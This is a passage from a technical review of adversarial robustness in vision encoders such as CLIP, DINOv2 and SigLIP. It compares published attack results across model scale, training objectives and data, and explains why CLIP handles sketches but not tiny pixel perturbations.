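The apparent gain from larger models depends on the attack. From the smallest to the largest model, accuracy rises by 18.5 points under NES and by 8.7 under single-step FGSM, but stays at zero under BIM. Successful perturbations therefore exist within the budget for every model, but weak attacks succeed less often on the larger ones.

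The median perturbation does grow, by a factor of about 2.5. The published medians have only one significant digit, so the true factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7. Part of the growth may also come from better clean accuracy. ResNet50 gets about 40% of ImageNet wrong without an attack. If those images count as a distance of zero, the overall median is at about the 16th percentile of distances for the images it classifies correctly. ResNet50x16 gets 29% wrong, which puts its median at about the 29th percentile. The median would then rise even if correctly classified images were no harder to attack.

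Architecture seems to matter more than this amount of scaling. CLIP's ViT-B/32 needs far less computation than ResNet50x16 and was trained on the same data, yet its median is 0.0008.

The distance to the smallest successful perturbation can grow by a factor of 2.5 while accuracy stays at zero, as long as that distance remains far below the budget for almost every image. The budget of 8/255 is about 157 times the median distance for ResNet50 and 63 times the median for ResNet50x16. The two models' accuracies would differ only at budgets of a fraction of a colour step.

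*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) tested larger models at a smaller perturbation budget. It ran the first two attacks of AutoAttack at 2/255 against OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and two larger models from OpenCLIP, an open project that replicates and extends CLIP. Clean ImageNet accuracy rises slightly with size, from 76.4% for ViT-L/14 to 77.2% for ViT-H/14 and 77.8% for ViT-g/14. Under attack, all three models score 0.0%. Fooling ViT-g/14 may still take a larger perturbation than fooling ViT-L/14, but we can't tell from scores of zero at 2/255.

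### Do attacks on small encoders work on large ones?

A larger encoder might still offer some protection if attackers had only enough compute to create perturbations on a small one. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, computed attacks on six CLIP models, three from OpenAI and three from LAION, and tried each attack on all six and on two convolutional LAION models. Their method needs no class names. It turns the image's embedding as far as possible from its original direction, using 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, which is visible in many pictures. They added momentum and random resizing, two techniques that help a perturbation work on other models.

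The table gives accuracy on a task with 100 ImageNet classes for five of the models. Bold figures are white-box results.

| Attack computed on | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-B/32 | LAION ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.0% | 87.1% | 86.2% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | **0.5%** | 55.2% | 18.4% | 56.0% | 61.7% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.8% | **3.3%** | 62.8% | 51.4% | 54.6% |
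| LAION ViT-B/32 | 7.2% | 46.8% | **0.2%** | 39.6% | 46.8% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 35.1% | 19.6% | 36.0% | **1.4%** | 18.6% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 34.1% | 15.2% | 35.9% | 13.2% | **1.3%** |

White-box accuracy is close to zero at every model size, ranging from 0% to 8.2% across the study's four tasks. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores highest on each task, but its lead probably reflects the attack more than the model. The attack pushes an image's embedding away from its starting point, which usually changes the label but isn't optimized to do so. AutoAttack's first two methods reduce the same model's accuracy to 0.0% with an eighth of the budget, though on a harder task with 1,000 classes.

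Adversarial perturbations made using small encoders transfer only partly to large ones. An attack on LAION's ViT-B/32 reduces the accuracy of LAION's larger ViT-H/14 from 91.2% to 46.8%. The same attack reduces the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 7.2%, even though OpenAI trained that model separately on different data. Encoders with the same architecture but different training data can therefore have more similar weaknesses than encoders of different sizes from the same organisation.

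Attacks computed on LAION's larger encoders transfer better to other models. Perturbations from its ViT-B/32 leave the seven other models with an average accuracy of 40.6%, compared with 30.2% for ViT-L/14 and 26.6% for ViT-H/14. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that this may relate to model size. OpenAI's models don't fit that explanation, because attacks from its ViT-L/14 transfer the worst of the three. They leave other models at 56.0% accuracy on average, compared with 51.3% for ViT-B/32.

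Of the two convolutional models, the larger one, ConvNeXt-XXL, keeps 4 to 13 points more accuracy than ConvNeXt-L under each of the six attacks. So a larger encoder can be harder to fool with a perturbation made on another model. Attackers can offset some of this advantage by making the perturbation on several models at once. When Inkawhich and colleagues combined LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, the average accuracy of the remaining models fell to 15.3%.

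### Varying data and size separately

There appear to be no white-box tests of OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, DFN, EVA-CLIP or SigLIP 2 that vary dataset size and model size separately. The nearest substitute is an older study of supervised classifiers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) compared models that Google had pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million labelled images. The largest set is close in size to the one OpenAI used for CLIP. All the models had further training on ImageNet before the tests.

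The table below gives results for two vision transformers, ViT-B with 86 million parameters and ViT-L with 307 million. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are two of the six categories that Zimmerli and colleagues later used. The last column gives accuracy under white-box PGD at 1/255.

| Model | Pretraining images | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 52.2% | 21.9% | 14.3% |
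| ViT-B/16 | 12.8 million | 84.0% | 65.8% | 38.0% | 10.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 300 million | 84.1% | 67.7% | 53.0% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.3 million | 76.5% | 49.3% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 12.8 million | 85.1% | 70.0% | 40.6% | 16.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 300 million | 87.1% | 76.1% | 65.3% | 19.7% |

With more data, ViT-B/16 got better at classifying corrupted photographs and artistic renditions but worse at resisting PGD attacks. The larger ViT-L/16 improved in both respects.

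The benefit of a larger model also depended on the amount of data. Under PGD, ViT-L/16 was slightly behind ViT-B/16 after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 5.9 points ahead after 12.8 million and 14.3 points ahead after 300 million. Perhaps a small network trained on a lot of data relies on more fragile features, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to adversarial perturbations. Between their smallest and largest datasets, robustness improved for ViT-L/16 and all four convolutional networks, but not for ViT-B with either patch size. ViT-L/32's robustness rose from 16.0% to 24.7%, then fell to 17.6%. They used 1,000 images, so differences of two or three points could be chance, but the fall for ViT-B/16 is larger than that.

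The attack was also fairly weak. It ran for eight iterations and changed each pixel channel by at most an eighth of a colour level each time, so a channel could reach the limit of one colour level only if its gradient never changed sign. A stronger attack would lower all the figures and might change their order. Even under this weak attack, the best transformer kept less than a third of its clean accuracy.

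Other work on classifiers is similarly mixed. According to *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K improves the adversarial robustness of ordinary ViTs and of ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design, but reduces that of Swin transformers. Model size was only weakly related to robustness unless the models had trained on perturbed images. The paper attributes this to the poor robustness of ordinary models, and differences are indeed hard to see when every score is near the minimum.

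*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the width of a single convolutional network, Inception v3. With ordinary training, an intermediate size was the most robust, but when the training set included adversarially perturbed images, robustness kept rising with size, with some exceptions under iterative attacks. Scale may therefore help more when combined with adversarial pretraining, which *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies to CLIP.

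### How far ordinary scaling might go

For CLIP under ordinary pretraining, scale has so far made the smallest successful perturbation somewhat larger but has not raised accuracy at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. For half of all images to withstand attack at 1/255, the median distance to a successful perturbation must be at least 0.0039, about eight times that of ResNet50x16. If every sixteenfold increase in computation multiplied this distance by 2.5, reaching 0.0039 would take about 500 times the computation of ResNet50x16. This estimate assumes that a trend across four models continues, and rounding in the published medians alone widens it to a range from less than 100 times to more than 10,000 times.

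Public models would allow a much better measurement. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) lists versions of ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp, a filtered collection of about 1.4 billion pairs. Judging by their labels, the LAION-400M and DataComp versions were each trained on about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats, so comparing them would separate the number of different images from the length of training. The DataComp images were also filtered differently, and ruling out an effect of filtering would require random subsets of one collection.

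Such a test should measure the smallest successful perturbation for each image. It should use only images that all the models classify correctly, so that better clean accuracy isn't mistaken for robustness. Accuracy at 2/255 would not help, since ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14 both score 0.0%.

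## Does the training objective matter?

No training objective tested so far protects an encoder from a strong white-box attack. CLIP learns from captions, DINO and DINOv2 from matching a teacher network's output, MAE from filling in missing pixels, and ordinary classifiers from labels. Under the strongest published attacks, each encoder's accuracy falls to about 6% or less unless it has also trained on perturbed images. The objective may affect how large a perturbation must be to fool the encoder, but the ranking of objectives changes with the attack and with what researchers put on top of the encoder.

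### Self-distillation against labels

Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) made the first white-box comparison of DINO with supervised vision transformers in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*. They attacked four models on the same 3,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, although the caption of their results table mentions the whole set. In the table below, the smaller budget of 0.001 is a quarter of a colour step, and the larger budget of 0.03 is nearly eight steps.

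| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 76.8% | 49.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 56.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 43.9% | 8.0% | 0.1% |

Rando and colleagues conclude that supervised and DINO transformers do not differ significantly in robustness. This holds for PGD at 0.03, but only because every model's accuracy is close to zero. Under the other two attacks, the ViT-B/16 models do differ. The supervised model scores 15 points higher under single-step FGSM, while DINO scores 9 points higher under PGD at a quarter of a colour step. With 3,000 images, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three points. The PGD result deserves more weight, since single-step attacks often fail to find adversarial perturbations that exist. DINO therefore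 seems to tolerate slightly larger changes than the supervised model, though these changes are too small for an image file to store.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared more objectives under closely matched conditions. Their eight main models are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, seven without labels and one with them. The supervised model's accuracy on ImageNet averaged 34.5% across several attacks. Four of the self-supervised models did better, led by MoCo v3 with 40.5%, and three did slightly worse, including DINO with 34.2%. These averages include universal perturbations, a weaker attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image, so they don't show which model is most robust to the strongest attack.

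The details of training mattered at least as much as the type of objective. MoCo v3 and SimCLR both use a contrastive loss, which pulls two views of the same image together and pushes other images away, but SimCLR kept only 32.1%. Successive versions of MoCo lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the first improvement mainly to extra layers between the encoder and the loss, and the second to another such module and larger batches. Self-supervision's advantage shrank when they fine-tuned the whole network for a new task and largely disappeared in segmentation and detection.

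### Attacks that need no labels

It is difficult to compare CLIP fairly with DINO and MAE because zero-shot CLIP classifies images using class texts, while DINO and MAE need a trained classifier. An attack that is designed only to move an image's embedding away from its original position avoids this problem because it needs neither class texts nor a classifier.

It is then hard to decide what counts as a large distance, because multiplying all of an encoder's embeddings by ten makes every distance ten times larger without changing how well the encoder works. Cosine similarity removes that effect, but it can still mislead if all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction. For example, if two images have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, which looks like near agreement. If the average embedding is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1),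 whose similarity is −1.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, therefore subtract the average embedding $\mu$ of a sample of images before measuring similarity. For an encoder $f$, their attack uses PGD to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\big)$$

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, propose comparing the damage with the distances between different images. One of their measures is the breakaway risk:

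$$P\big[d(f(\hat{x}),f(x'))<d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the perturbed version of image $x$, $x'$ is another random image, and $d$ is a measure of distance. If a perturbed dog photo is closer to half of all other images than to its original, its breakaway risk is 50%. The measure works for any encoder, whatever the scale of its embeddings. Petrov and Kwiatkowska benchmarked leading encoders with their measures, and no encoder was best on all of them.

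Pulfer and colleagues ran their attack for 50 steps with a limit of 8/255 and a target for overall image quality equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 colour steps. The table shows the attack's effect on four ViT-B encoders with linear classifiers, tested on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. MSN is a self-supervised method that trains a student network, given a partly masked image, to match a teacher's output for another view of the image.

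| Encoder | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Under feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ImageNet | 85.0% | 5.4% |
| MAE | ImageNet | 71.5% | 6.2% |
| MSN | ImageNet | 85.8% | 9.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 90.5% | 0.2% |

MSN's lead depends on the choice of attack. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the classifier's output directly, MSN fell to 5.1% and MAE to 5.9%. DINOv2 kept 4.4% under that attack, more than under the feature attack. Neither attack is always stronger, so a fair comparison should count an image as robust only if it survives both. Pulfer and colleagues also report that feature attacks are much less effective than task-specific ones on some model families, including MAE. This can happen when a feature attack moves an embedding a long way in directions that the classifier ignores.

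The feature attack also damages several tasks at once. The next table shows results for the smallest DINOv2 model on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| Attack on DINOv2 ViT-S | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| On the features of the image patches | 0.1% | 11.6 |
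| On the classifier | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation output | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The attack on the segmentation output leaves 40.6% of classifications correct. The feature attack damages each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task, even though it requires no knowledge of either one.

Larger DINOv2 models fail too. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2024) tested all four sizes, each with and without register tokens, which are extra learned inputs that remove artefacts from a transformer's attention maps. The eight models scored between 79.8% and 86.3% on unaltered ImageNet images, but between 0.0% and 0.9% after 30 steps of PGD at 8/255. Their segmentation scores fell from over 40 to below 5. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) needed only 3/255 to reduce the smallest model's score on PASCAL VOC from 94.9% to 0.00%. DINOv2 was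 vulnerable to these attacks despite having the best score in the 36-model study of visible changes.

### CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 on the same task

The cleanest comparison of CLIP with the two self-distilled encoders comes from research on how people judge image similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) uses the NIGHTS dataset, in which each item has a reference image, two alternatives, and a human choice of which alternative is more similar to the reference. The encoder's answer is the alternative whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's, and it is correct if it matches the human choice. The test needs no text prompts or trained classifier.

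Croce and colleagues perturbed the reference image at 4/255 with 100 iterations of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. They also fine-tuned each of the three encoders on perturbed ImageNet images, using the same method, and repeated the attack.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 71.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 72.2% |
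| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The attack makes the encoders choose the wrong alternative nearly every time, whereas guessing would give 50% accuracy. With their original training objectives, the three encoders differ by about one percentage point in accuracy under attack, and adversarial fine-tuning raises each by roughly 70 points.

DINO's 1.1% may reflect a real but very small advantage. In another experiment, Croce and colleagues detected explicit images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection, and attacked at 8/255 without using that collection. Under attack, the detector still caught 12.7% of the explicit images with DINO and 4.0% with CLIP. On clean images, CLIP did better, with 92.6% against DINO's 86.8%.

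### Why did one attack fail against DINOv2?

A study of detectors for AI-generated images seems to contradict these results. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer classifiers on three frozen encoders to tell real photographs from synthetic images. White-box PGD at 8/255 fooled the detectors built on CLIP and on Swin, a supervised transformer, on 100% of the images they had classified correctly, but fooled the DINOv2 detector on only 62%. The team's own attack, which uses the encoder's weights but not the classifier's, reached 56% on DINOv2.

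Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training on both whole images and patches makes its features more stable, and that register tokens help by removing the sharp gradients that PGD exploits. The results in *Robustness Tokens* count against both explanations. All eight DINOv2 models there had the same training objective, and all fell below 1%, with or without registers.

The task alone can't explain the difference either. CLIP and Swin failed completely on the same detection task. DINOv2 scored 0.0% on NIGHTS at half the budget, even though NIGHTS also has only two possible answers, which might make a model harder to fool.

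That leaves the attack as the most likely cause, probably in combination with the classifier trained on DINOv2's features. Musso and colleagues ran PGD for 14 steps, compared with 30 to 100 in the studies where DINOv2 collapsed. Fourteen steps were enough to fool CLIP and Swin, so the DINOv2 detector was harder for this attack to fool. That can happen without real robustness, for example when PGD stalls on an overconfident classifier. BIM likewise missed most of the adversarial images that DeepFool found for the supervised ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10.

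Musso and colleagues treat white-box PGD as an upper bound on what attackers with less knowledge could achieve. But 62% is a lower bound on the share of images for which an attacker could fool the detector. Running the same test for a few hundred steps, with a loss that doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident, would show how much of the remaining 38% reflects real robustness.

### What else differs between the encoders

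Even with a strong attack, the classifier on top can change the result while the encoder stays the same. A linear classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class. To replace the true class $y$ with a rival $k$, an attack must move the embedding $z$ by at least

$$\frac{(w_y-w_k)\cdot z+b_y-b_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}$$

Zero-shot CLIP uses text embeddings as the weight vectors of a linear classifier with no offsets. The distance from an image embedding to the boundary between two classes is its lead, the difference between its similarities to the two texts, divided by the distance between the text embeddings. For a lead of 0.04 and two unit-length text embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the distance to the boundary is about 0.063. If training a linear layer on labelled images doubled the lead without changing the denominator, an attack would have to move the same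 embedding twice as far. Comparing zero-shot CLIP with DINO plus a trained linear layer therefore tests the classifiers as well as the encoders.

Fine-tuning the whole network changes the encoder itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) compared MAE with a supervised baseline after 100 epochs of training on ImageNet labels. MAE was 11.9 points less accurate under PGD and 4.5 points less under AutoAttack. BEiT, which also learns by predicting hidden patches, did about as well as the baseline, so masking alone doesn't explain MAE's lower accuracy under attack. With frozen encoders, Pulfer and colleagues found MAE about as fragile as DINO. These results need not conflict, since the first is for a fine-tuned MAE and the second for a frozen one. Kaiming He and colleagues found that even MAE's clean accuracy with a linear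 layer on the frozen encoder is largely uncorrelated with its accuracy after fine-tuning.

Image resolution matters too, because a 448-by-448-pixel image gives the attacker four times as many channel values to change as a 224-by-224 one. Croce and colleagues avoided this problem by running all their encoders at 224 pixels.

Differences in training data confound the comparison. The CLIP model tested was trained on LAION-2B, DINO on ImageNet, and DINOv2 on 142 million selected images. DINO and DINOv2 also differ in patch size and training tasks, and Meta produced the smaller DINOv2 models by distilling the largest one. We therefore can't tell which of these differences made DINOv2 lose the 1.1% that DINO kept.

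The effect of model size depends on the task. When Pulfer and colleagues used DINOv2 to find photographs of the same building, the feature attack reduced the smallest model's score on easy queries from 82.1 to 0.6 and the largest model's from 85.2 to 7.4. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three DINOv2 models, protected by a defense, on detecting product defects, and the smallest held up best under PGD. A study that compares a small encoder of one type with a large encoder of another could therefore find either type more robust, depending on the task.

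### SigLIP and the newest encoders

The evidence on SigLIP is less direct, because most of it comes from PaliGemma, a vision-language model that passes SigLIP's output to a language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only SigLIP's features and measured PaliGemma's answers. Its caption score, which reflects similarity to human-written captions, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers and from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions.

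These remaining accuracies don't show that SigLIP is more robust than DINOv2, even though DINOv2's was 0.0%. A language model that received no useful information from the image could still get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, and it could guess that a kitchen photo shows one sink. A stronger attack can also lower accuracy further. At 3/255, Belousov and colleagues reduced PaliGemma's accuracy on number questions from 72.7% to 50.3% with PGD, and to 32.4% with an attack that averages gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the image.

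*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tested SigLIP with attacks that push an image's embedding towards a chosen target. SigLIP's results were about the same as undefended CLIP's at every attack budget, and far from those of four encoders trained for robustness. SigLIP also differs from CLIP in scale and training recipe, so the test can't isolate the effect of its sigmoid loss, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

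There appear to be no published white-box tests of SigLIP 2 or DINOv3. Both add training objectives that might affect robustness. SigLIP 2 combines image-text matching with self-distillation and masked prediction. DINOv3 adds Gram anchoring, which *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) describes as a way to keep patch features stable during long training. This does not necessarily keep the features stable when pixels change. Anyone could run the feature attack on both encoders, because their weights are public and the attack needs no labels or class texts.

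## Why does CLIP cope with sketches and unusual photographs but not with tiny perturbations?

CLIP does well on sketches, paintings and unusual photographs mainly because its training data contained such pictures. More varied data lowers a model's average error on the images it is likely to be given. An attacker instead searches among tiny changes to one image for the change that makes the model do worst, and ordinary training images provide almost no information about how the model should handle the altered image.

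### Separating robustness from accuracy

A natural distribution shift is a change in the kind of unmodified images a model is given, such as sketches instead of photographs. The table shows Wang and colleagues' measurements of how CLIP's ResNet50 and a supervised ResNet50 perform under five such shifts.

| Test images | CLIP | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 76.1% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected in the same way) | 52.6% | 62.7% |
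| ObjectNet (odd angles and backgrounds) | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, embroideries and other renditions) | 60.5% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 22.8% | 0.8% |

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other images too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness. For a model $m$, it is

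$$\rho(m)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(m)-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(m))$$

Here $\beta$ gives the accuracy on shifted images that we would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 ImageNet classifiers that had no special robustness training. On a logit scale, where $\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the classifiers lie close to a straight line, so $\beta$ needs only a slope $w$ and an offset $b$:

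$$\text{logit}(\beta(x))=w\,\text{logit}(x)+b$$

If the supervised ResNet50 lies on the line for ImageNet-R, then $\beta(76.1\%)=35.1\%$. An ordinary model with the lower ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ResNet50 should do worse than that, so $\beta(59.9\%)$ is below 35.1% and CLIP's effective robustness is more than 60.5 − 35.1 = 25.4 points. If we also assume a slope of 1, $b$ is −1.78, $\beta(59.9\%)$ is about 20%, and CLIP's effective robustness is about 40 points.

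This example is slightly rough because ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A proper calculation uses standard accuracy on the same 200. Having fewer classes also helps explain why CLIP can score higher on renditions than on ordinary photographs.

### Captions or images?

CLIP differs from a supervised classifier in several ways, any of which might be the cause. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

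To test the effect of language on robustness, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these captions with CLIP's loss and another on the same images' class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two models had roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, meaning accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

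Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset that does make CLIP robust. It has about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They took an encoder pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

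Two other possible causes, contrastive training and the choice of prompt, contributed little to CLIP's effective robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet images without text gave almost none. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some prompts seemed to increase effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, which has the same effect as mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses.

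The evidence on dataset size is less direct. Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which training on random subsets changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues, who ran some of these experiments on subsets of ImageNet, warned that size might matter only in much larger datasets. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) provide some evidence at that scale in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They compared overall accuracy with accuracy on images that have a particular visual feature, such as an unusual texture. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend.

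That leaves the choice of images as the main cause. But the caption experiment was small, and its best CLIP model without added class-name templates reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so it doesn't rule out that captions help at the scale of OpenAI's training. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a larger group of models. Sixteen CLIP encoders trained on web data were robust to the shifts, while CLIP encoders trained on ImageNet with captions had no effective robustness.

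### What is it about the data?

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution. If diversity itself were the cause, combining data sources should improve robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with six web sources, using the same ResNet-50 architecture and at most 15 million pairs in most experiments.

No source was best on every shift. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. A model trained on an even mixture of YFCC and LAION was less robust than one trained on the better source alone and more robust than one trained on the other, even when Nguyen and colleagues used all 30 million pairs. Adding a source can therefore dilute the benefit of a better one, which suggests that robustness depends on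 how well the training images match the test images.

CLIP's training data might even contain the test images themselves. To check, Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled images in YFCC100M, a Flickr collection they treat as part of CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a set of artificially altered images. They conclude that overlap may explain part of CLIP's robustness. But the removed images may have been easier than the rest, and removing easier images would also lower accuracy.

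Retraining the model avoids that problem, because the test stays the same. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues started with about 200 million LAION pairs and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images and left a dataset no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is, at least as measured by similarity in another CLIP model's embedding space.

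Retraining CLIP without near-copies of the test images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the retrained one (68.3%) would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. Effective robustness, the margin over such a model, therefore fell from about 36 points to 31. The near-copies account for roughly 15% of the original margin, so they are not the main explanation for it.

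However, the procedure left other sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it could delete similar dog sketches but keep sketches of cats and horses. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a stricter test, in which CLIP trained on LAION photographs with no renditions. It did much worse on renditions than a model trained on an equally large random sample, although renditions make up only an estimated 8% to 14% of such a sample. CLIP needs to have trained on sketches or similar art, though not on nearly the same sketch.

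This also casts doubt on Zimmerli and colleagues' suggestion that handling artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. They based it on four CLIP models that had different training data but did about equally well on ImageNet-R. All four had trained on large web collections, which probably all contained plenty of art.

CLIP's advantage is uneven, as we would expect if it does well on what its training data covers. Tu and colleagues found CLIP models more robust than others on six of ten visual factors, including texture and colour, but less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 26.7% for CLIP's ResNet50 and 39.2% for the supervised ResNet50. They suspect that CLIP's training data lacked such images.

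Training on web data can even create a weakness. When Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet image, the supervised ResNet50 got 68.7% right, but CLIP got only 22.6%. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, so CLIP has probably learned to rely on written words.

### Is effective robustness biased in CLIP's favour?

Shi, Carlini and colleagues argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that CLIP's apparent robustness depends on using ImageNet as the standard test. ImageNet test images resemble the training data of an ImageNet classifier more closely than they resemble CLIP's. A model that scores low on the standard test is also expected to score low on the shifted one, which makes its actual score look impressive. When they used a test set drawn from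 YFCC as the standard, the ImageNet classifiers appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 than the CLIP models trained on YFCC.

They proposed predicting accuracy on shifted images from two standard accuracies, $x$ on ImageNet and $y$ on a test set drawn from the web data:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y))=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

Average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for 14 CLIP models trained on LAION data, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for 13 trained on YFCC. ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy between models, while the two accuracies together explained 98%.

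Larger models kept a little of the advantage. Shi and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, whose effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. They can't apply the method to OpenAI's CLIP because it requires a test set drawn from the model's own training data, which OpenAI hasn't released.

The correction leaves CLIP's accuracy on sketches unchanged, but it shows that a model's accuracy on familiar web images and on ImageNet largely predicts how well it recognises them. If the LAION test set contains renditions, as LAION itself does, controlling for accuracy on it also removes some of the skill that ImageNet-R measures. Whether to call CLIP "robust" therefore depends on the comparison, but both versions of the measure suggest that its advantage comes from its training data.

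### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose a model $f$ meets images $x$ with true labels $y$ from some distribution $D$. Its ordinary error rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A natural shift replaces $D$ with another distribution, such as sketches, and the error rate is still an average. An attack changes what goes into the average:

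$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big]$$

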